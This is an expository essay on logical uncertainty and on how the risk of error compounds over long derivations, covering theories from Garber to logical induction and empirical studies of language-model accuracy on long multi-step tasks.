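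Garber suggested using probability theory as a "hand-held calculator" for one problem at a time, not as the blueprint for a robot scientist. The user enters a list of sentences, such as *h*, *e* and "*h* implies *e*", and the calculator treats each as a single unit with no internal structure. Its possible states are all the ways of marking these units true or false. Some states mark "*h* implies *e*" false even if *h* does imply *e*, so the user can coherently doubt it. To give "implies" some meaning, Garber required *e* to be true whenever *h* and "*h* implies *e*" are both true.

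He gave a numerical example in which *e* is old evidence and has probability 1:

| | *h* implies *e* | *h* does not imply *e* |
|---|---|---|
| *h* is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| *h* is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

At first *h* has probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist discovers that *h* implies *e*, only the left column remains, and the probability of *h* rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Garber proved that for any starting values strictly between 0 and 1, and nearly any *h* and *e*, there are infinitely many distributions in which the discovery raises the probability of *h*.

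But the same method also allows confidence to fall. If we put 0.1 in the top left cell and 0.3 in each of the others, *h* still starts at 0.4, and learning that it implies *e* lowers it to 0.25. Garber's theory therefore makes Einstein's increase in confidence possible without explaining why it was reasonable. Garber expected the details of the historical cases to support him, but he left them to others to work out. Glymour agreed that the discovery of a connection between theory and evidence was what mattered. He thought the interesting question was what kind of connection it had to be, and that the change in degree of belief was at best a by-product.

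Some omniscience also remains, because the user must still be certain of every tautology built from the listed sentences with "and", "or" and "not", even when the list is too long for a truth table. Yet Garber's condition is too weak to make implication transitive. The user could be certain that A implies B and that B implies C, and still give "A implies C" a probability of one half.

The forum post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* defends a position close to Garber's. It argues that a poker player can use probability theory without being certain of Fermat's last theorem, because the theorem isn't a combination of statements about cards. One commenter replied that a reasoner whose language can't express the theorem assigns it no probability at all, which is different from being uncertain about it. A more damaging reply considers hypotheses that are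 computer programs, one of which searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and prints the observed data only if it finds one. To work out how probable this hypothesis makes the data, a reasoner needs to know whether the search succeeds. Evaluating a hypothesis can therefore require mathematical knowledge even when no theorem is among the statements being assigned probabilities.

In 2004 Gaifman proposed a version of probability for reasoners with limited resources. It requires coherence only within a limited collection of sentences, and only for deductions the reasoner can carry out there, so the reasoner no longer has to know theorems with enormous proofs. However, the probabilities depend on which collection the reasoner is considering, and they may become incoherent when the reasoner adds more sentences.

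### Approaching coherence in the limit

Another strategy is to keep full coherence as the goal and let the reasoner approach it over time. In 2012 Abram Demski described a program that gives a probability estimate for each sentence at every stage of its run. The estimates for each sentence converge, and their limits form a coherent distribution. This doesn't conflict with the impossibility argument, because nobody can compute how far a given estimate is from its limit. Demski also wanted the limiting distribution to give the infinite list of Peano's axioms, taken together, a probability above zero. If a reasoner multiplied in a factor of 0.9 for each new axiom, the probability of the whole list would be zero.

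The weakness is that a limit doesn't constrain any particular stage. At stage *n*, Demski's approach requires certainty only about theorems with proofs of length *n* or less. Garrabrant and colleagues object that a program could meet this standard while giving a theorem any probability at all until it found the proof. For example, it could give probability 1 to both "this computation outputs 0" and "this computation outputs 1", and correct itself only after running the computation, when the estimate is no longer needed.

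In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues added a requirement so that a reasoner could learn general laws from instances. The probability that every number has a property must equal the limit of the probability that the first *n* numbers all have it. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true. Each of its instances is then a theorem, since a short computation confirms that 4 = 2 + 2, that 6 = 3 + 3, and so on. Every finite collection of instances therefore has probability 1, so the conjecture does too, whether or not it has a proof. Applying the requirement repeatedly gives probability 1 to every truth about the whole numbers, including those that the axioms don't settle.

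Will Sawin and Demski proved in the same year that no program's estimates can converge to such a distribution. They also considered programs whose estimates do converge, and approach certainty about every true statement of the same kind as Goldbach's conjecture, which a single counterexample would refute. Under some plausible coherence conditions, such a program must eventually give very low probabilities to some true statements of the same kind as the twin prime conjecture, which says that there is always another example further along. So even a program with unlimited time can't learn all the general truths of arithmetic from their instances.

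### The Benford test

Researchers at MIRI then studied the guesses a reasoner makes before reaching the limit. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) required a program to answer within a fixed time and proposed a test of whether its answers were sensible.

The test uses a sequence of numbers that grows very fast. The first is 3^3, which is 27. The second is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers, 3^3^3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s in it. Probably no one will ever know its first digit. But every number in the sequence is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, by which the digit *d* comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d). This is about 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Six of the first twenty powers of 3, or 30%, begin with a 1.

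Someone who has to guess quickly whether the third number begins with a 1 should therefore give it a probability of about 0.301. A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for "the *n*th number begins with a 1" converge to log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30103. A programmer could cheat by writing this figure into the code, so Garrabrant and colleagues also defined a general version for any sequence of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. This means that no simple program running within the time limit can pick out a subsequence whose share of true sentences differs from the overall rate by more than chance would explain. The allowed difference is smaller for simpler programs and for longer subsequences.

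A program has difficulty deciding which earlier sentences to learn from. The claim that the third number begins with a 1 belongs with other claims about first digits, but also with claims about powers of 3, about huge numbers, and claims that are 50 characters long, and the share of true claims may differ in each group. For each candidate probability, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm looks for the simple group of sentences whose record is the strongest evidence against that probability, and then for a simple, narrower group whose record counters that evidence. It returns the probability with the weakest remaining evidence against it.

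They proved that the algorithm passes the general test. It also passes the original test if the first digits contain no pattern that a fast program could exploit, but nobody has proved that assumption. The result applies only in the limit, and the time allowance can be astronomically large. They also did not know whether the algorithm's probabilities converge for undecidable sentences, or whether any program could both pass the test and converge to a coherent distribution.

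### Inductive coherence

The following year, Garrabrant and colleagues approached the problem through logic. A reasoner can often see how statements are related long before it can tell whether they are true. Suppose a program *f* takes a number and outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever. Exactly one of these will happen on the input 1,000,000, and a reasoner can see this without running *f*, so the probabilities it assigns to the three outcomes should add up to 1.

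Inductive coherence turns this into a requirement on estimates that improve in stages. If a program can write out three lists of sentences in polynomial time, and the axioms prove that exactly one of the three *n*th sentences is true for every *n*, then the sum of the stage-*n* estimates for those three sentences must approach 1 as *n* grows. Two further conditions require the estimate for a contradiction to approach 0 and certain sequences of estimates to converge.

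These conditions also imply that if a fast program lists only theorems, the estimates for the theorems on its list approach 1, even if their shortest proofs grow too quickly for the reasoner to keep up by searching for them. Demski's earlier approach could not guarantee this. The conditions further imply that the estimates for any single sentence converge, and that their limits form a coherent distribution.

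Garrabrant and colleagues adapted Demski's method to show that a program can meet the requirement. At each stage, the program calculates what would happen if it used coin tosses to write random programs, where a given short program is more likely to appear than a given long one. It treats each random program's output as a list of claims about arithmetic, and accepts those claims if a limited search finds no contradiction with the ones it has already accepted. Its estimate for a sentence is the chance that the sentence ends up among the accepted claims. Later stages use more random programs, so one that lists a given family of theorems is almost certain to appear. The search for contradictions also gets longer, which eliminates rival programs that make false claims.

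The method is far too slow to be practical. The fifth stage alone involves 32 random programs with 32 coin tosses each, so calculating the probability by brute force would require checking about 10^308 possible outcomes.

Inductive coherence also has not been shown to produce the frequencies that the Benford test requires. Consider the nine claims that the *n*th number in the Benford sequence begins with 1, with 2, and so on up to 9. An inductively coherent reasoner's estimates for these claims add up to nearly 1, but as far as anyone has shown, it could still put almost all of its confidence on 7. Similarly, Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect that such a reasoner would give the obvious probability of 10% to the 10^100th digit of pi being a 7. The Benford algorithm learns such frequencies, but nobody had shown that its probabilities respect the logical relations between sentences.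 In their paper on inductive coherence, Garrabrant and colleagues said they did not yet know how to reconcile the two approaches. Later in 2016 they proposed logical induction, which does both. It treats probabilities as prices, and sets them so that no bettor whose strategy runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

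## How does the risk of error grow with the length of a derivation?

Even a finished derivation may contain a mistake, and Ayer claimed that the risk is proportional to the derivation's length and complexity. A model with two numbers shows when his claim holds.

### The exponential model

Let *e* be the step error rate, the probability that a step is wrong given that all the earlier steps were right. Suppose it is the same at every step. The first step is right with probability 1 − e. If it is, the second step is also right with probability 1 − e, so the probability that both are right is (1 − e)². By the same reasoning, the probability that a derivation of *n* steps contains no error is

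P(no error) = (1 − e)^n

While the risk is small, it is close to n × e. If e is 0.1%, n × e gives 1% after 10 steps and 10% after 100, while the true risks are just under 1% and 9.5%. Ayer's "proportionate" is therefore about right in this range, and his "complexity" fits too, since harder steps have a higher e. The approximation fails for longer derivations. After 1,000 steps, n × e is 100% but the true risk is 63%, because many of the faulty derivations contain more than one error and n × e includes every error.

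We can also turn the formula round and ask how long a derivation can be if it must succeed with probability *s*:

H = ln s / ln(1 − e)

| Step error rate | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Someone who needs 99% reliability can therefore use derivations only about 1/69 as long as someone who accepts 50%, whatever the error rate per step.

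This formula also implies that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the derivations a reasoner can complete, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A reasoner that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step will hardly seem better on a test of single steps, but it can complete derivations ten times as long. To keep doubling that length, it has to keep halving its error rate, from 1% to 0.5% to 0.25%, and each halving raises its step accuracy by less than the one before.

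### LeCun's argument against language models

The computer scientist Yann LeCun used the same formula to argue that today's language models have no future. These models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and choose each token based on the text so far. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pictured all possible texts as a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". At a New York University seminar in September 2025, he again called such models "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

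In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun calls the argument's weakest premise, that errors are independent, "a very strong assumption", but he still maintains that the drift away from correct answers is exponential. He wants systems redesigned to plan before they write. Such a system would search for an abstract representation of a good answer, scoring how badly each candidate fits the question, and only then turn the result into words.

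LeCun's slide gives no value for e, the probability of a fatal error at each token, so we can't calculate the length at which a model should fail. To get a 10,000-token answer right half the time, a model could make a fatal error on no more than about one token in 14,400. Whether a model can achieve that rate depends on the model and the task.

One commenter in the forum discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replied that models that write out their reasoning sometimes make a mistake, then correct it and reach the right answer. The probability of a wrong answer can therefore fall as the text gets longer, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) identifies the commenter as the writer Gwern.

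Another commenter defended a different version of LeCun's worry, arguing that small differences between a model's text and the human text it learned from accumulate until the text is unlike anything in the training data. The model then has no examples of how to recover. Someone replied that an unusual text can still be correct, since what matters is whether each step makes sense given the steps before it. The defender also conceded that a model's grammar may never break down, because the internet contains many small grammatical slips followed by correct sentences. On this view, models should struggle most with writing such as scientific papers, where people publish their conclusions but not their false starts.

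Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. If a token counts as an error only when no continuation could lead to a correct answer, then recovery is impossible by definition. But most slips don't qualify, and we have no reason to expect the rate of those that do to stay constant throughout a text. If every slip counts, the rate is easier to measure, but the model can recover from some errors, so the formula no longer gives the probability of a correct answer.

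The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, that the reasoner never recovers from an error, and that the conclusion needs every step. Dropping each assumption changes the prediction differently. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and proposes to test the assumptions on models that work with a proof checker, but reports no results.

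### Unequal error rates

Suppose a reasoner faces equal numbers of easy and hard problems. It never makes a mistake on the easy ones, and its error rate on the hard ones is 2% per step. The average of the two rates is 1%, but the results are very different from those of a reasoner with a 1% rate on every problem.

| Steps | Success if every problem has e = 1% | Success if half have e = 0 and half have e = 2% |
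|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 50% |

By 500 steps, the reasoner has failed on nearly all the hard problems and none of the easy ones, so its success rate stays near 50% even as derivations get longer. Someone who measured e on short problems and applied the formula would have predicted near-total failure.

The mixture also makes the reasoner seem to improve with practice. At the first step, 1% of its derivations go wrong. After 100 steps, 88% of the derivations still free of error are on easy problems, so only about 0.23% go wrong at the next step. The rate falls because most derivations on hard problems have already failed, even though the reasoner hasn't changed. The same effect complicates measurements of how often AI agents fail on longer tasks.

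Error rates can also differ within a single derivation. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that only a few "key" tokens carry much risk, such as factual claims and logical connectives, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. If *k* of the *n* tokens are key, then

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

The prediction depends on how *k* grows. In the following table, key tokens have an error rate of 1% and other tokens are always correct.

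| Number of key tokens | Success at 10,000 tokens | Success at 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 9% of all tokens | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| Square root of the length | 37% | 0.004% |
| 10 more for each tenfold increase in length | 67% | 55% |
| Never more than 50 | 61% | 61% |

The evidence supports the top row better than the others. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If that share stays fixed as texts get longer, the decay is slower but still exponential. Their more optimistic rows hold only if the share shrinks with length, which they present as a hypothesis. They acknowledge that no one has measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

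They also assume that the error rate of the other tokens approaches zero as context accumulates, but the chance of success can still fall. Suppose a token's error rate is 1 divided by its position, so 0.1% at the thousandth token. The chance of an error-free text still halves every time the length doubles. In a long calculation like adding 91 seventy-nine times, every step matters, so the number of key steps grows in proportion to the length.

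A model's error rate per step may also rise during a derivation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes that this rate increases steadily with depth because the model tracks the state it has built up less and less accurately. If the rate starts at 0.1% and grows by 0.001 percentage points per step, it is only 0.6% at step 500, but the probability of getting that far without an error is 17%, compared with 61% at a constant 0.1%.

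### Dependent errors and unnecessary steps

Independence matters less than LeCun's concession suggests. The step error rate is already conditional on the earlier steps being right, so by the chain rule of probability we can multiply the success rates of the steps whether or not errors depend on one another, as Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA*. If a first mistake makes later mistakes more likely, the chance of an error-free derivation doesn't change, because the derivation already contains an error.

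Dependence does matter if e is an overall average, for example the total number of errors in many derivations divided by the total number of steps. Consider derivations of 100 steps with an average error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, 37% of the derivations have none. If errors come in runs of about ten, because one misread figure makes several lines wrong, around 90% have none. If every derivation contains exactly one error, none are error-free. In each case, Ayer's proportional rule, n × e, still gives an upper limit on the average risk.

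Many arguments include steps that the conclusion doesn't depend on, such as asides, double checks and abandoned attempts. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error and only 60 of 100 steps feed into the conclusion, the chance that all the necessary steps are correct is 55%, compared with 37% if all 100 were needed. The conclusion may also be true by luck despite an error, which is enough for someone who only wants the answer but not for someone who wants a proof.

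### Recovery

A reasoner that can correct its mistakes moves between two states, right and wrong. At each step it goes from right to wrong with probability e, and from wrong to right with probability *r*, the correction rate. If it starts out right, the probability that it is right after *n* steps is

P(right) = r/(r + e) + [e/(r + e)] × (1 − r − e)^n

The last factor shrinks towards zero, so accuracy settles at r/(r + e), where the reasoner corrects old mistakes as often as it makes new ones. If r is zero, we are back to (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, the results are:

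| Correction rate | Right after 100 steps | Right in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% |

Even a reasoner that misses nine errors out of ten at each step can therefore work indefinitely at 91% accuracy. This is the most important gap in LeCun's argument, but a levelling-off in accuracy isn't good evidence of recovery. With e and r both at 1%, the formula becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^n. The mixture of easy and hard problems gives exactly the same formula, although it involves no correction. Miranda plans to compare how well the recovery and exponential models fit graphs of success against length, but the recovery model could fit better just because the problems varied in difficulty. Someone has to read the derivations and look for corrections to tell the two explanations apart.

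The long-run figure can also overstate how well a reasoner is doing. Suppose a person keeps track of whether a running total is odd or even. Each slip flips the answer and the next slip flips it back, so "corrections" happen as often as errors and accuracy settles at 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Long-run accuracy depends on the ratio of the error rate e to the correction rate r. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) hypothesizes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to fix. If a stronger model had a tenth of the error rate and a tenth of the correction rate, its long-run accuracy would be no higher.

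The two-state model also assumes that every mistake can be corrected. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a third state, permanent failure. In its example, each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming permanent. The survival rate eventually halves about every 23 steps without correction, and about every 270 steps with a correction rate of 50%. The decay is still exponential with correction, because some errors become permanent before they are corrected. Recovery therefore prevents exponential decay only if every error remains correctable. Otherwise, the long-run decay rate depends on how often errors become permanent.

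### When errors stay bounded

So far we have treated each step as either right or wrong, but in many calculations an error has a size, and later steps can shrink or magnify it. For example, we can find the square root of 2 by starting with a guess, averaging it with 2 divided by the guess, and repeating with the result. Starting at 1.5, this gives 1.4167 and then 1.41422. If we mistakenly write 1.6 instead of 1.4167, the next values are 1.425 and 1.41425, so the slip adds only one or two rounds. Long multiplication has no such correction, so a slip stays in the answer.

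Suppose each step adds a new error of size 1 and multiplies the error it inherits by a factor *a*. After *T* steps the total error is 1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1). After 100 steps this is about 10 if *a* is 0.9, exactly 100 if *a* is 1, and about 138,000 if *a* is 1.1. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) finds the same three regimes in a general model of step-by-step reasoning. Its version of *a* is the product of two numbers, one for how much an error in a question affects the answer and one for how much earlier errors affect the next question.

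In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) worked out the corresponding factor for a neural network that reads all its earlier outputs at every step. For each pair of steps, they take the largest factor by which a small change in the earlier output can change the later one. An error can reach the final step by many routes, so they multiply the factors along each route and add up the products. The sum can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but it stays bounded if the factors are small enough.

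They proved that bounded error is possible for simple networks trained to fit linear and quadratic functions. These networks learn to carry out gradient descent, which, like the square-root procedure, moves towards the answer from its current estimate, so old errors fade and more steps make the result more accurate. A general claim that long chains of reasoning must decay therefore can't hold for every network and every task. This includes the exponential loss that *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) predicts even for tasks without branching.

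The evidence from language models is less encouraging and much more limited. Li and colleagues trained three small models to run graph algorithms, such as finding the shortest path through a network of ten points. Errors grew quickly as the number of steps rose from one to six. The theoretical limit also rose, but it was about 8 times the actual increase for one model and at least 100,000 times for the other two, so it is a poor guide to the size of the error. Training the models to be less sensitive to their earlier outputs raised accuracy by 3.5% on average over seven tasks, and by 8.2% on longer inputs.

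### Length depends on what we may assume

All of these models depend on the number of steps, and computing 91 × 79 takes three steps by mental arithmetic but 7,189 from the axioms. If each step had a 0.1% chance of error, the short route would succeed 99.7% of the time and the long one less than 0.1% of the time. Counting on by one is easier than subtracting 91 from 7,280, but the long route would be as reliable as the short one only if a person slipped no more than once in about 2.4 million steps.

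Gödel's speed-up theorem of 1936 shows that better axioms can shorten some proofs enormously. For example, a sentence of arithmetic can state that it has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than 10^100 symbols. If it had such a proof, it would be false, and Peano arithmetic could refute it by checking that proof, so the system would be inconsistent. The sentence is therefore true if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can then prove it by checking all the shorter candidates, but any proof needs at least 10^100 symbols. If we add an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, we can turn this argument into a proof of manageable length. More generally, for any computable function we choose, a suitable stronger system shortens some proofs by more than that function, but we then have to trust the new axiom.

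Stored results also shorten derivations without requiring new assumptions. In *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*, Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026) measure the depth of a statement relative to a base of available premises. Anything in the base has depth 0, and any other statement is one level deeper than the deepest premise it directly rests on. They divide the base into a core, from which everything else follows, and shortcuts, which are stored consequences of the core. Adding a shortcut never increases the depth of any statement and doesn't change what follows from the base. A stored theorem adds no information by Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measures, but it saves a bounded reasoner work every time it is used.

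Depth in this sense can be smaller than the number of steps. Adding eight numbers in pairs has depth 3 but takes seven additions, and a slip in any of them makes the total wrong, so the risk of error depends on the number of additions.

Stored lemmas (results proved for use in later proofs) can greatly reduce that risk. Suppose a lemma takes 100 steps to prove, a larger proof uses it 50 times, and the chance of error per step, e, is 0.1%. Proving the lemma afresh each time takes 5,000 steps, with a 0.7% chance of making no error, while proving it once and looking it up afterwards gives a 90% chance of getting it right. But if the stored lemma is wrong, the mistake affects all 50 uses and every other proof that relies on it.

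### Steps, tokens and working time

LeCun's *n* is the number of tokens, but a step of reasoning usually takes several. If a step takes 20 tokens and each token has a 0.05% chance of making the step wrong, the step error rate is about 1%. A wordier explanation of the same step adds tokens without adding reasoning. If the error rate per token were constant, a model would multiply 91 × 79 most reliably by stating the four-digit answer immediately, because every line of working would add risk. Writing out the working helps because it replaces one difficult step with several easy ones, so the error rate per token falls as the number of tokens rises.

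Sinha and colleagues also distinguish a step from a turn, which is one exchange with a model and may contain many steps. If a model gets 99% of its turns right, its error rate per step is much lower when each turn requires 100 steps than when each requires one.

Measurements of AI agents often use another unit, the time a skilled person would need for the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, defines its time horizon this way. Sinha and colleagues use their formula to show that the horizon could grow exponentially even as gains in step accuracy shrink. Converting between steps and hours requires assuming a fixed number of steps per hour. But an hour of copying figures may contain thousands of easy steps, while an hour spent looking for the right lemma may contain only a few hard ones, so two tasks that take the same time can carry very different risks of error.

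## Do language models make more errors as derivations get longer?

Language models fail more often when a task has more steps, even when no step is harder than the last. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) cites, among other early evidence, a 2023 study in which Dziri and colleagues found that models did poorly on multi-step problems such as arithmetic and logic puzzles. But a longer problem usually also gives the model more text to read and more to keep track of, and some of the steps may be harder. To measure the effect of length itself, researchers have to add steps while keeping each one equally easy.

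### Adding up numbers from a dictionary

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that gives the model the knowledge and the plan, so it only has to carry out the steps. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the first two words are "alone" (46) and "brain" (−45), the right answers are 46 and then 1.

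They ran this test 100 times on each of seven open models, Qwen3 with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4 to 27 billion. They told the models to give the total without any working. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per step would produce this result.

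The error rate also rose during the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. So the rise doesn't come from mistakes carrying over. Later additions are slightly harder because the running total tends to gain digits, but this probably explains little of the rise.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers tested each part of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up a word and at adding two numbers unrelated to earlier turns. When they received each number directly and had to add it to a running total, their accuracy slowly fell. It fell much faster when they also had to look up the number. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of a changing total while doing something else.

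Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, although most of the smaller ones were just as accurate on the first turn. This fits the horizon formula, in which a tiny gain in accuracy per step makes a large difference over a long run.

### Errors that lead to more errors

As a run goes on, the model's context (the text it can read when it produces its next answer) gets longer, and more of that text consists of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two changes, Sinha and colleagues wrote the earlier answers themselves, choosing what share would be wrong, and then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

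Even when every earlier answer was right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1, so a longer context does some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute this effect to training, because language models learn to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a record full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another.

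The much larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse as the share of inserted errors increased.

Self-conditioning makes further errors more likely once a model has made a mistake, which matters most in long tasks where a few mistakes would otherwise be tolerable. It doesn't change the chance of an error-free run, because that depends only on avoiding the first mistake.

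Developers use reinforcement learning to train "thinking" models to write out long working before they answer. When Sinha and colleagues switched on thinking in the Qwen3 models, the effect disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, which may weaken its tendency to continue a pattern. Another is that the software deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn without it. The models' working did not refer back to their earlier answers.

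Other remedies helped less. Gemma3 models still self-conditioned when asked to reason step by step. Asking Gemma3 to recheck its previous total helped at first, but the extra text soon filled its context. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Showing a model only its last few turns helped more, but this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

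Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, which sets questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. In one case, an agent kept rewording the same search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are rough because it is often debatable which step in a run was a mistake.

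The growing errors that Li and colleagues found in their small models are harder to interpret. The study compared a model's error on the last step of a graph algorithm when it had read its own earlier steps with its error when it had read the correct ones. Each step of such an algorithm uses the results of earlier steps, so a wrong result can make the next step wrong even if the model carries out that step correctly. Sinha and colleagues' scoring avoids this problem.

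### The longest runs

In another test, Sinha and colleagues gave all the words in one message and asked only for the final total. They looked for the longest list that a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach that accuracy on lists of more than six words. Thinking models could handle far longer lists. The last column gives the constant step error rate that would produce each result under the exponential model.

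| Model | Words added at 80% success | Implied step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The researchers ran the most expensive models only 20 to 50 times per setting, so the figures are approximate. In theory, a neural network could also add a list of numbers all at once rather than in sequence, so they repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which computer scientists believe can't be shortened in the same way. The models could not multiply even two matrices without writing out their working, and thinking helped a great deal again.

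Developers have since replaced all the models in the table. The newer frontier models tested for *Think Fast* (2026) seem to have a similar limit when they work without writing out their steps. The best could reliably follow a chain of five or six hops, each leading from one data item to the next. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the large gains of the past few years seem to depend on writing the steps down.

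In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that scrambles a message into a 32-character code. A single wrong digit during the procedure ruins the result. The computation took 196 calls to simple software tools, which did the arithmetic. The model only had to make the calls in order and carry four large numbers from one to the next.

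With one hosting provider, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those codes were correct. If errors came at a constant rate, this 62% success rate would mean about one error in 400 steps. But another 71 runs ended without a code, some because the researchers stopped them during development and others because the model looped or quit early, so the true success rate is between 20% and 62%.

The failures looked systematic. Seven failed runs skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the algorithm's 64, and none of the successful runs did. The most common new mistake was in the one operation the model had to do itself, reordering the four numbers after each round. A formula that uses the same error rate for every step averages over differences like these.

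Pai and Xian also found that the model's success rate collapsed when they removed its working from earlier turns. When they moved the same words from its reasoning channel into its ordinary messages, it usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. These results seem to conflict with the idea that thinking models avoid self-conditioning because the software deletes their old working. But Sinha and colleagues' models repeated the running total in every answer, whereas some of the reordered MD5 numbers may have appeared only in the working. If so, deleting old working is safe only when the model has recorded the current state somewhere else.

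### Accuracy that falls faster than exponentially

The exponential model predicts that each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, tested this on GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5 (Pro and the smaller Flash), without letting them run code or use other tools. They used three tasks:

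- replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet;
- adding two numbers with the same number of digits;
- multiplying Pauli strings, which are rows of symbols from quantum physics. The model applies a small multiplication table at each position and keeps track of one overall factor.

They set about 100 problems at most lengths and counted an answer as right only if every symbol was correct. Not every language model did every task, but the tests produced 19 curves of accuracy against length. The exponential model fitted none of them. Accuracy stayed high at shorter lengths and then dropped sharply, at a length that ranged from 7 to 344 symbols depending on the language model and the task.

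Hou and colleagues describe this with a modified formula:

P(all correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1))

Here N is the length, β₀ is roughly the error rate of a single step, and α is the factor by which the rate grows with each extra unit of length. If α is 1, this reduces to the exponential model. The fitted values of α lie between 1.003 and 1.10, but even a value near 1 has a large effect over a long string. The following table assumes β₀ is 0.1%.

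| Length | Success if α = 1 | Success if α = 1.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 88% |
| 100 | 90% | 49% |
| 200 | 82% | 0.003% |

Three other formulas with a sharp drop fit the data about as well, so the evidence supports the drop but doesn't favor this equation over the others. Hou and colleagues also borrowed a model from the physics of magnets, in which the correctness of each position affects every other position. They say they assumed the growth with length in that model, so it doesn't explain why the growth occurs.

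The letter task is the most surprising case because each letter can be replaced without knowing any of the others, so a wrong running total can't be the cause. Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions affect one another, but this doesn't strictly follow. Accuracy would fall in the same way if errors were independent but a longer string raised the error rate equally at every position. They scored only complete answers, so we can't tell whether the extra errors came late in the string or throughout it. Each prompt also contained ten problems, so a 100-letter problem was part of a reply of about 1,000 letters.

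Splitting a task into parts can improve accuracy, which suggests that the error rate per step is not constant. If it were, two runs of 50 steps would be as likely to both be error-free as one run of 100. When Hou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro split Pauli strings into parts, the length it could handle with 50% success rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less under the same strict scoring because it often made mistakes when recombining correct parts.

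### Context size, state tracking and guessing

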